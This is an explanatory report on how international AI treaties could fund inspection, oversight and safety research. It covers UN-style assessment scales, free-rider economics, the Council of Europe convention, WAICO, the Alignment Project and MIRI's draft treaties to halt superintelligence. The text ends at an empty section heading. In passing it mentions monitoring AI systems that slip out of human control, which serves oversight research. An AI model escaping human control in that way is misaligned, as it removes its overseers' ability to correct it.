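# Funding obligations in international AI treaties: paying for compliance and for research on safer alternatives

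## What a treaty can require governments to pay for

A funding obligation is a treaty provision that requires a party to provide money, staff, equipment or other resources for a stated purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews agreements that researchers and campaigners have drafted since 2023, under which states would limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Most of the drafts set a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and attach duties to models above it. The paper's own proposal would require audits of each such model and of its developer's information security and management. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could halt development. A treaty like this would need several funding obligations, including for the auditors'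 pay and for research into less dangerous ways of getting what people want from AI.

### Four uses of money

Governments would pay for the treaty body and its inspectors, their own regulators, support for parties that cannot afford to comply, and research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly lists compliance monitoring, help with implementing standards, and safety research as separate jobs for international bodies.

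The most familiar expense is inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends them into chemical ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares these two bodies with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under that convention until defectors exposed it. A treaty can also leave inspection to the parties themselves. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, the United States and Russia inspected each other, and a US government agency trained the American inspectors and escorted the Russian ones. The latest of those treaties, New START, dropped permanent monitoring of missile factories, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that expense may have been one reason,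 along with greater trust.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how analysts could use public information to spot AI systems slipping out of human control. It proposes that philanthropists fund most of this monitoring, so that none of the money comes from the companies being monitored. It concedes that philanthropists are not accountable to voters and that most current funders are in the United States, with a smaller group in the United Kingdom. Philanthropic funding might be adequate for analysts who read public sources, but it would be a strange way to fund inspectors with a legal right to enter a data centre, since a donor could stop their pay at any time.

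Much of the spending would be domestic. If national institutes do the auditing, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, each party needs one with staff who can test a leading model. By early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such an institute or something close to it. Other parties would have to build their own or use another party's.

Some governments could not afford to pay for compliance themselves. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run by the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, with the Global Environment Facility (a fund for environmental projects in developing countries) as a precedent. These funds would pay for research, infrastructure and public data, which looks at least as much like development aid as like help with compliance, and drafters would have to decide which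 of the two they wanted to fund. The ozone treaty's fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", the extra that compliance adds to what a country would have spent anyway. Help can also give countries a reason to join a treaty. Both the IAEA and the chemical weapons body support their members' peaceful use of the technology they police.

For research, Ho and colleagues sketched an "AI Safety Project" that would gather leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They identified two problems that money alone may not solve. Companies may not share their models, and researchers hired away from the leading laboratories may have been more useful there. A research obligation may therefore have to cover access to models and in-kind contributions (equipment, staff or computing capacity) as well as cash.

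Safer alternatives are AI methods or systems that would provide the wanted benefits at lower risk, together with the research needed to develop them. That research covers alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and verification. One example is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, a system that would explain and predict the world without taking actions in it. Other work keeps the existing kind of AI and puts safeguards around it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI scientists from several regions drew up, devotes one of its three research areas to monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong. The warning system in *Signals in the Noise* is another example, aimed at whole countries and companies. No government could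 yet buy any of these as a finished replacement for today's most capable models, so a treaty that funded safer alternatives would be funding research with an uncertain outcome, which is harder to cost than a purchase.

### The legal forms, from strong to weak

Drafters have five main ways to write a duty to pay.

| Form | How the amount comes about | When a state is in default |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | An agreed formula, usually based on national income, gives each party's share of the budget | The day after the due date |
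| Fixed share of a joint project | Partners negotiate percentages, or items of equipment, at the start | When it fails to deliver its share |
| Duty to spend at home | The treaty names a task or a level of spending, and each government runs its own budget | When spending falls short, if the parties can agree on what counts |
| Collective target | A group of states promises a total without dividing it | Hard to say of any one state |
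| Voluntary contribution | Each state decides for itself | Never, unless it has made a binding pledge |

Anyone can work out what a particular state owes on a particular day under the obligations near the top of the table, but nobody can for those near the bottom. The ranking is rough, because a duty to spend a set amount at home, checked by an auditor, may bind a government more tightly than a share in a project it is free to leave.

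Spending at home appeals to governments because the money goes to their own laboratories and civil servants. But a ministry that already funds work on software reliability can relabel it as AI safety research and report that it has met its duty without spending anything new. Lawyers and aid officials call this the problem of additionality, meaning whether the money would have been spent anyway. The draft treaties to halt superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) use the options at the two ends of the table, with compulsory dues for inspection and voluntary money for research.

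### Conduct, result and small phrases

The wording of a duty matters as much as its form. International lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a state breaks if it fails to bring about the outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which it breaks only if it fails to try hard enough. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on this distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that a state under an obligation of conduct acts wrongfully if it does not use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them all and still falls short. Merely formal steps do not satisfy an obligation of result, so a state that must adopt policies has to adopt ones that can reach the goal. The court also warned that the two kinds of obligation overlap and that neither is automatically more demanding.

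"Each party shall pay $50 million by 31 January" is an obligation of result, and a bank statement is enough to show whether a state has met it. "Each party shall use its best efforts to raise funds for safety research" is an obligation of conduct. Proving a breach requires showing what the state could have done and didn't, and the effort required varies with the state's means and the seriousness of the risk.

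Small changes in wording can weaken a duty further. If the $50 million clause included "within available resources", the word "shall" would still make it binding, but the government would decide through its own budget what is available, and a state that set nothing aside could argue that it owed nothing. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights uses a stricter phrase, "to the maximum of its available resources", which at least lets others question how the state spent the rest of its money. Replacing "shall" with "should consider" would probably remove the duty altogether.

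Judges may resist some of this softening. The International Court of Justice considered the phrases "give full consideration" and "take full account" in the UN climate convention, which apply to funding among other things. It found that they leave states some discretion but that the duty is still binding. It also held that the Paris Agreement, which specifies no amount, requires rich states to provide climate finance at a level that allows the treaty to achieve its aims. A poorer state could use that reasoning to argue that a token payment is too little, but it would still have no specific amount to claim.

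### How an assessment scale works

An assessment scale sets the share each government pays. The best-known is the United Nations scale, which the General Assembly revises every three years. Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to pay the organisation's expenses in the shares the Assembly sets, and the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments* (2024) sets those shares for 2025 to 2027.

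The calculation starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods and converted into dollars, normally at market exchange rates. Countries with heavy foreign debt get a deduction, and poorer countries then get a discount. If a country's income per head is below the average for all members, its assessable income is reduced by 80% of the percentage gap, so a country with half the average income per head gets 40% off. Richer members make up the difference. Finally, each member's rate is set to at least 0.001% and at most 22%, with a lower maximum of 0.01% for least developed countries.

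The United States is assessed at that ceiling. China's rate is 20.004%, up 4.75 percentage points from the previous scale, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. At these rates, the American share would be $759 million and the Chinese share $690 million. China's actual net bill was lower, at $641,361,387, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026). Tuvalu, at the bottom of the scale, owed $31,790.

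Drafters of an AI treaty could easily copy this scale, but they might not like the result, because the scale is based on income and advanced AI development is far more concentrated than income. Some states would surely argue for a scale based on computing capacity, so that the countries creating most of the risk pay most of the cost of inspections.

Each state's share also depends on which other states join. The United States never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the treaty's secretariat has to divide the budget among the remaining members in proportion to their UN rates. In the contribution table of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), this raises Algeria's share from its UN rate of 0.087% to 0.113%, an increase of about 30%. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the other members' shares would rise by a similar proportion, and the treaty would achieve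 less.

### Why states underpay for shared research

Even with a good formula for contributions, states are still tempted to let others pay. Suppose that ten states each give $100 million to a joint programme of AI safety research, and that every dollar yields 30 cents of benefit to each of the ten. The budget is $1 billion, and each state receives $300 million of benefit, a net gain of $200 million. If one state withholds its contribution, the budget falls to $900 million and each state's benefit falls to $270 million. The state that withheld nets the full $270 million, while the nine that paid net $170 million each.

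The same reasoning holds however many other states pay. Each dollar a state spends brings the group three dollars but returns only 30 cents to that state. In general, if there are *n* states and each gains *b* from every dollar spent, the research is worth funding together when *nb* is greater than 1, but a self-interested state will not pay when *b* is less than 1. Here *nb* is 3 and *b* is 0.3, so if all ten states follow their own interest, none pays and each nets zero.

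*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that countries have an interest in collaborating on certain safety research even when they see each other as competitors. The ten states share this interest, but it doesn't get the money paid.

A penalty of more than $70 million would make withholding a contribution unprofitable, if anyone could collect it. Alternatively, the treaty could take effect only once enough states have signed. Three contributors would get back $90 million each, less than they paid, whereas four would get back $120 million each and come out $20 million ahead. But the six states outside the treaty would also get $120 million each without paying, and each of the four would rather be in their position. The parties could also agree that if one stops paying, all stop. The defaulter would then get nothing instead of $270 million, but the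 threat is not very believable, because the other nine would give up $170 million each by carrying it out.

The example assumes that everyone can use the results and that all ten states value them equally. A country with a large AI industry might get back more than a dollar for each dollar it spends, and would then pay even if nobody else did. Nobody has measured the 30 cents for real safety research, so how closely it fits the example is a matter of judgement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives reasons to think the fit is fairly good, because exploratory safety research is expensive at the start and much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, so too little of it probably gets done. The paper describes public grants as essential. It also suggests a more unusual remedy, compulsory insurance for AI developers. If the insurer were a mutual owned by the developers,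 this requirement would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive more broadly: each actor gains when others invest in safety and prefers that they pay for it.

### What the law offers when a state does not pay

General international law applies to non-payment even if a treaty has no clause on the subject. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), any breach makes a state responsible to others. The International Court of Justice listed the consequences in its climate opinion. The state must still perform the duty it broke, end the breach if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the damage it has caused. It may also have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach.

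Reparation for unpaid dues is simple in principle, because the debt is a known sum. Reparation for breaking a promise to fund research is much harder to obtain. It requires a "sufficiently direct" and certain causal link between the wrongful act and a particular loss, so a claimant would have to show what scientists would have discovered with money they never received. Where a treaty protects a common interest, every party may also demand that the offender perform its duty, though a party that has suffered no injury cannot claim compensation for itself.

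The parties can also respond by suspending or ending the treaty, wholly or in part. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this after a "material breach", meaning that a state has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. Persistent refusal to fund the inspectors might qualify. This remedy seems poorly suited to an AI treaty, because suspending the limits on dangerous AI would free the state in arrears from the rules that matter most.

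Countermeasures leave the treaty in force. They are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding a benefit due under another agreement, which an injured state takes to push the offender back into compliance. The commission's commentary, reprinted by the law students' association ILSA, describes them as temporary and says they must be necessary and proportionate. The injured state must normally first call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. A government would be unlikely to go through all this over a few million dollars, and if it simply withheld its own dues in return, the inspectors would have even less funding. Many organisations rely on a milder penalty of their own, loss of voting rights.

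A court could order payment, but only if both states have accepted its authority. States can accept the authority of the International Court of Justice in a treaty clause, in a general declaration or for a single case. The court's climate ruling was an advisory opinion, which is not legally binding. Drafters who want judges to rule on arrears have to write consent into the treaty, and some governments may refuse to sign for that reason.

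A government that is willing to pay may not control the money. In the United States, Congress votes the funds for UN dues. For the 2024 fiscal year it provided $1.54 billion for the account that pays dues to the UN and other international organisations, and $1.37 billion for the account that covers most UN peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. If a legislature votes too little, the state still owes the full amount. International law treats the acts of any state organ as acts of the state, a rule the International Court of Justice restated in 2025. A parliament's refusal to pay therefore puts the country in breach, but no foreign government can make the parliament change its vote.

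Domestic commitments on AI have already proved short-lived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 2023 US executive order that required developers of powerful AI to share safety details with the government, a requirement that ended after a change of administration. A treaty could partly protect its funding from such reversals by requiring each legislature to approve the first few years of funding before its government ratifies. If a legislature refused, the other states would then know early enough to recalculate their contributions.

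## What existing AI agreements commit governments to fund

Governments have signed two international AI agreements that include compulsory payments. The Council of Europe drew up one, and China led the other. Neither sets an amount for safety research, which depends on grants that donors can stop.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but have more choice about how.

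The convention is not yet in force, so nobody owes anything under it. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. It will take effect just over three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after that count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

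The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. The EU's 27 member states do belong, but the European Commission argues in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that only the Union should join, because EU law already covers the subject. The Commission would ask for the member states to join as well only if the EU failed to get 27 votes in the convention's governing body. For now, the three ratifications have to come from European states outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

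#### Paying for the meetings

The convention's governing body, the Conference of the Parties, discusses how the treaty is working and makes recommendations. Council of Europe staff support it. The organisation's members pay for this through its ordinary budget, as the European Commission explains, even if they have not joined the convention. Turkey, for example, has not signed but would still bear a small part of the cost.

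Parties that do not belong to the Council of Europe have to pay separately under Article 23, which provides that they "shall contribute to the funding" of the conference's activities. Of the present signatories, this would apply to the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. EU countries would in effect pay twice, once as members of the Council of Europe and once through the EU budget. A state cannot avoid the obligation by attaching a reservation to its ratification, since the convention allows only one kind of reservation, which is for federal states and does not concern funding.

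The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)6* (2022) already sets a formula for these payments, which applies to non-members that join any of the organisation's conventions. The secretariat calculates the convention's staff and operating costs and adds 27% for administration. It then adds the non-member to the scale it uses for members' dues and charges it the resulting share of the total.

Suppose the AI convention cost €1 million a year to run. With the 27% added, the total would be €1.27 million, and a state with a 5% share would owe €63,500. A small country with a 0.1% share would owe €1,270 under the formula, but the resolution sets a minimum of €7,530, which rises each year with French inflation. These are tiny amounts for a government. They would pay for some officials, meeting rooms and interpreters, but not for inspectorates like those that nuclear and chemical weapons treaties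 rely on.

The resolution's formula applies only where a convention has no specific provision of its own. Article 23 may count as such a provision, because it has the non-member and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set the contribution "jointly". A note from the Council of Europe's treaty office (2025) says that states considering membership must pay in accordance with the resolution, so the organisation evidently expects to use the formula. But a large non-member such as the United States could argue that the convention entitles it to negotiate. If the talks failed, it would have a duty to pay but no agreed amount.

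The convention has no penalty of its own for late payment. The resolution applies article 10 of the Council of Europe's Financial Regulations, with any necessary changes, to contributions from non-members. The Conference of the Parties may restrict a state's participation only on grounds connected with serious violations of human rights and the rule of law, which do not include arrears. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so a court could order payment only if both sides agreed to use one. A party can also leave on little more than three months' notice.

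#### Paying for oversight at home

Article 26 is the potentially expensive clause. Each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance and must ensure that it has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources" to do so effectively. This duty to spend at home is worded fairly strongly. "Shall ensure" suggests an obligation of result, and the clause lacks the usual qualifier "within available resources". A government would struggle to defend naming its data protection authority as the overseer if it gave the authority no extra staff and left it unable to handle complaints.

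A breach would be hard to prove because the convention sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and what counts as "necessary" depends on how much AI a country uses and how the overseer works. Parties must report on their implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference decides the format of these reports, so it could ask every government for the overseer's budget and staff numbers. This would make the duty easier to check with little extra work and without amending the convention.

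Even then, much of the spending might not be new. The European Commission plans to implement the convention entirely through the EU's AI Act and other existing law, and describes the Act's enforcement system as fully consistent with the oversight clause. The Commission also notes that the convention does not affect parties' own budget procedures. In the EU, at least, it would be hard to identify a regulator's salary that is paid because of the convention. Article 26 could have a larger effect in a country with no AI regulator.

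The overseers would also have a limited remit. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and it does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A regulator with ample funds under article 26 could therefore spend them all on checking recruitment software and welfare decisions, and never examine how a company trains its most capable model. The draft treaties to halt superintelligence focus on that training.

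#### Research and help for poorer states

The convention doesn't require parties to fund research, and its nearest provisions are much weaker than article 26. The convention calls on each party to allow, "as appropriate", supervised environments for developing and testing AI. Parties must "encourage and promote" digital skills, including those of the people who assess risks, and a government could probably satisfy that with a few university courses. The convention also encourages parties to cooperate in preventing harm. They must exchange useful information "as appropriate", including about risks that come up in research, which could help safety researchers but doesn't provide funding.

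The convention also creates no fund for poorer parties. It encourages parties to help states that have not joined to follow its rules and perhaps become parties later, but it does not similarly encourage help for parties that cannot afford their oversight body. This omission may matter little among the current signatories. It would matter more if countries with small civil services joined, because they would have to pay for compliance with article 26 from their own budgets.

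### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The second agreement is mostly about access to AI. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more countries have since signed, seven of them on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026) and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists all 37 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any EU country has signed, and Georgia is the only state to have signed both this agreement and the Council of Europe's.

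SESEC calls the 37 signatories "member states", but signing does not oblige them to pay dues. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, according to a commentary on its text by the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). Such a low threshold would let the organisation start quickly, possibly with three governments paying for everything.

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale that the organisation's Council sets, based on each state's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. The agreement contains no amounts, and Magliveras expects the details to come in financial regulations that the Council has yet to adopt.

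The postal union is an unusual model, and Magliveras finds the choice hard to explain. It has ten contribution classes, ranging from 50 units down to one, plus a half-unit class for the least developed countries. The union divides its budget by the total number of units and charges each country for its share, so the largest payer owes at most 100 times as much as the smallest. By comparison, China's rate of 20.004% on the UN scale is about 20,000 times the minimum.

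China's share of the budget would depend heavily on who joins. If China were in the top class and the 28 other original signatories each paid one unit, China would owe 50 of 78 units, or 64% of the budget. With only two other members, it would owe 50 of 52, or 96%. Russia, Brazil and others would presumably pay more than one unit, so China's actual share would be lower. In the early years, the compulsory scale may matter less than how much China is willing to provide.

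A member could also have to pay a contribution that it voted against. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of the membership, or 20 of 29 members, so 14 could set the scale for everyone. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) This is ordinary for an assessed contribution, and it is firmer than the Council of Europe's arrangement, under which a non-member helps to set its own contribution.

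A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice, and withdrawal does not cancel what it already owes. Magliveras mentions no penalty, such as the loss of its vote, for a member that stays and doesn't pay. The Council might add one in the financial regulations. If it does not, other members would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility.

Article 9 also allows the organisation to accept contributions from non-member governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and income from joint projects. The Council must approve each contribution, and a gift must not distort the organisation's purposes. I would worry little about a technology company paying for training courses in Zambia, but I would worry more if the same company paid for work on technical standards, which the organisation also intends to align across countries.

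Most of the money will probably go towards spreading AI. SESEC lists its priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Addressing the risks of AI is one of the agreement's four purposes, and the capacity-building plans include joint research, so the Council could fund safety work. However, article 9 doesn't reserve a share of the money for it. The organisation has no inspectors and deals only with civilian AI.

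### United Nations money for AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring governments together to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither body can produce binding rules on AI, so there is no compliance for them to fund.

UN members must pay the organisation's regular budget in the shares described earlier, and that budget pays for the Secretariat. To the extent that Secretariat staff support the panel and the Dialogue, governments fund that work through compulsory dues, even if they have no interest in either body. Any extra money from donors is voluntary. An AI treaty could fund a small scientific panel the same way and avoid a new assessment scale, but the panel would then share in any cuts when large UN members paid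 late.

The UN's larger financial goal is to help developing countries use AI. In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose voluntary ways to finance this. He proposed a global fund and, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, said its target was $3 billion. The money would go towards skills, data and affordable computing power.

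That target is close to the UN's entire regular budget for a year. But the target is collective, so no particular country would be in default if the fund raised only a tenth of it. A fund for skills and computing power would also do little for compliance unless its rules directed money to it. Some of this spending could help anyway, since a country that trains engineers may later employ a few of them as regulators, but treaty drafters would be unwise to rely on that.

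### Government money for safety research

Most governments that fund AI safety research do so through their own institutes and without any treaty. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its own institute. A later government can reverse these national budget decisions without breaking any promise to other countries.

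The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Governments and other funders announced more than $11 million there for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound produced by AI). South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $3.8 million, and Australia A$2.2 million. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. Whatever happened to its grant, a pledge from an agency that a new president can close within months is a weak basis for a long research programme.

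The Alignment Project is more directly concerned with making advanced AI safe than research on detecting fake images is. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Canada's institute, British research agencies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined the project. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which matter because experiments in this field need expensive chips.

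By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project had awarded its first 60 grants to researchers in eight countries. This is the clearest example so far of governments jointly paying for research that might lead to safer alternatives. The fund is small, at about 1% of the UN's regular budget for one year, and part of it comes from the companies whose products the research concerns.

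Company money isn't necessarily a problem here. A public institute runs the fund, and someone who studies the mathematics of oversight does not have the same conflict of interest as an inspector paid by the firm they inspect. A more practical worry is that the fund depends on its donors' continued support. No partner has a treaty duty to renew its share, and no rule ties the fund to the industry's growth, as the proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety would. If several donors left after the first round, researchers would have no one to hold to account.

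The project has the advantage of speed, which a treaty fund might lack. It made its first grants about seven months after launch, while the Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature for more than two years and still lacks four ratifications. For research that may be out of date in a few years, I think a voluntary fund that starts now is worth more than a compulsory one that starts in 2030, though governments could do both.

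### Talks between rivals and promises by companies

Some agreements need very little money. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a planned channel for telling each other about incidents. Each side could pay for its own officials and equipment. Financing the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 took little more than an agreement to divide the cost of leasing the telegraph line. Joint investigation of incidents would cost more, because both sides would need technical staff able to examine a model and would have to agree on who pays for the tests.

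The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the costs with companies. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that firms signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

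When companies choose and pay their own auditors, compliance costs governments almost nothing. Under a levy, by contrast, firms would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the auditors. An auditor that depends on a company for its fee has a reason to avoid offending it, as the history of financial auditing shows. In finance, governments address this by licensing auditors and making them liable for bad work. A treaty could let companies keep paying their auditors if an independent body approved the auditors and received their reports directly.

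The commitments are voluntary, so a company that hired nobody would not be legally in breach of the accord. Consumer protection authorities might still take action against it if it had told customers that it had hired people. The accord binds no other government, and a Chinese developer has no reason to match the spending.

The table sets out where each of these arrangements stood in December 2026.

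| Instrument | Legal status | Purpose funded | Sum | Consequence of non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention: conference | Treaty, not in force | Meetings and follow-up | Set jointly with each outside party; the general formula has a minimum of €7,530, before inflation | The organisation's financial regulations apply; no compulsory court |
| Council of Europe convention: oversight | Treaty, not in force | National bodies that check compliance | "Necessary" resources, with no figure | A breach of the treaty, but hard to prove |
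| WAICO agreement | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | Mainly AI capacity and cooperation | Council to set, using postal union classes | Debt survives withdrawal; Magliveras mentions no penalty |
| Proposed UN fund for AI | Voluntary | Skills, data and computing in developing countries | Target of $3 billion | None |
| Institute network, 2024 pledges | Voluntary | Research on synthetic content | More than $11 million | None under any treaty |
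| Alignment Project | Grant programme | Alignment research | £27 million by February 2026 | None under any treaty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments by companies | Safety teams and outside auditors | Each company's own costs | None under the accord itself |

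## Draft treaties to halt superintelligence: compulsory dues for inspection, voluntary money for research

A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would need inspectors in data centres, because each country would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published two drafts of such a treaty. Governments have not signed any agreement on AI that would pay for these inspectors.

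*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a revision of it from that November. Both drafts ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Parties would also have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then monitor how the owners use the chips.

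### Who pays under the two MIRI drafts

| Clause | Book draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes dues | Every party | Members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Scale | Derived from the UN scale, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets | Whatever the Executive Council decides |
| Who adopts the budget | A conference of all parties, with one vote each | The Executive Council, by consensus |
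| Alignment and interpretability research | Voluntary contributions | Nothing in the articles |
| Research on verification | The agency leads it and parties support it | The technical body leads it and parties support it |
| Help for other parties | Voluntary contributions | No fund |

Under the book draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections, and Article III makes every party pay towards its regular budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency is funded similarly, with compulsory dues for inspection and voluntary contributions for technical help. Charging every party makes the agency less dependent on any one of them. At UN rates, the largest payer could withhold only 22% of the agency's income, whereas either the United States or China could withhold half if they split the bill equally under the November draft.

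The ceiling might be hard to negotiate. The Executive Council would set it by majority vote. Its 15 members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none has a veto, so eight members could set a ceiling that both the United States and China opposed. The conference would vote on the budget itself. Article III does not specify the majority required, but if a simple majority is enough, a large group of small payers could outvote the two states that pay 42% of the total. Either government might refuse to sign on those terms, and a halt would fail unless both joined.

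The November draft avoids this problem by having the same states pay dues and vote on the budget. Every other country could join the treaty without owing dues, which should help recruitment, since Scher and colleagues want nearly all states to take part. These countries would have no vote on the budget, although the Council may invite some of them to its debates. A country that joined the Council would start paying dues and gain a veto. If it became the third member and all three paid equally, the American and Chinese shares would each fall from a half to a third.

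The two budgets would also pay for different things. In the book draft, the agency's own staff inspect data centres, and the agency may need a facility where it can rerun a company's computing jobs to check its declarations. In the November draft, a Coalition Technical Body coordinates the work, while the United States and China each run a separate verification effort that draws on their intelligence services. Inspectors representing both countries must also approve, in person, every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Much of the cost of verification would therefore probably fall on national budgets rather than the treaty's budget.

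### A $500 million budget

Neither draft specifies a budget amount. The table assumes a budget of $500 million a year and that every UN member has joined. It applies the current UN rates (22% for the United States and 20.004% for China) and compares the result with other ways of dividing the cost.

| Division of $500 million | United States | China | All other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $110 million | $100 million | $290 million |
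| UN scale with a 15% ceiling | $75 million | $75 million | $350 million |
| Equal split between the two | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing |
| Split between the two in proportion to their UN rates | $262 million | $238 million | Nothing |

An equal split would cost the United States $140 million a year more than the UN scale would, and China $150 million more. Both could afford their $250 million share, which is roughly a third of what each is assessed for the UN's regular budget. That sum would buy about 8,000 H100s at the 2025 price, while the largest AI data centres have the computing power of more than 100,000. China might argue for dividing the total between the two countries in proportion to their UN rates, but that would save it only $12 million a year.

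The ceiling and floor in the book draft could shift more money than that. With a 15% ceiling, the United States would save $35 million and China $25 million, and the other parties would together pay 21% more. The smallest members would each owe $5,000 if the floor were set at the UN minimum of 0.001%, and $50,000 if it were 0.01%.

### How one member could block the budget

Under the November draft, the Executive Council needs consensus for every proactive decision. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same rule for budgets. Suppose the Technical Body had $500 million this year and asked for $600 million next year because companies had built new data centres. If either China or the United States refused, the increase would fail.

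The draft does not say what would happen if the Council failed to agree on a new budget. If the old budget continued automatically, the inspectors would keep their jobs, but with 3% inflation an unchanged $500 million would be worth about $431 million after five years. If each year's budget needed a fresh decision, a single refusal would leave the Technical Body with no budget. A government that wanted weaker inspections could vote no every year without breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it. Drafters could fix this by adding a sentence that continues the previous budget, adjusted for inflation, until the Council agrees on a new one.

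Arrears would be just as hard to handle. Under the November draft, the Council decides whether a party has violated the agreement, and the accused member is not excluded from that decision. A Council member that stopped paying could therefore block a finding against itself. Under the book draft, a majority of the Council could at least rule against a debtor. Neither the November draft nor Article III of the book draft has an automatic penalty for debt, such as loss of voting rights. The responses listed in both drafts, such as extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, seem better suited to illegal AI work than to unpaid dues.

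A deadlock would not end all checking, because the American and Chinese verification efforts have their own national funding and could continue. Governments also have a financial reason to fund the common inspectors. If the Technical Body cannot verify how a data centre's owners are using their chips, the owners must switch them off, so a government that withheld money from the inspectors could cause its own companies' chips to be shut down. However, each Council member may veto the Technical Body's decisions, so that government could try to block the shutdown as well.

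### Costs that fall on each party

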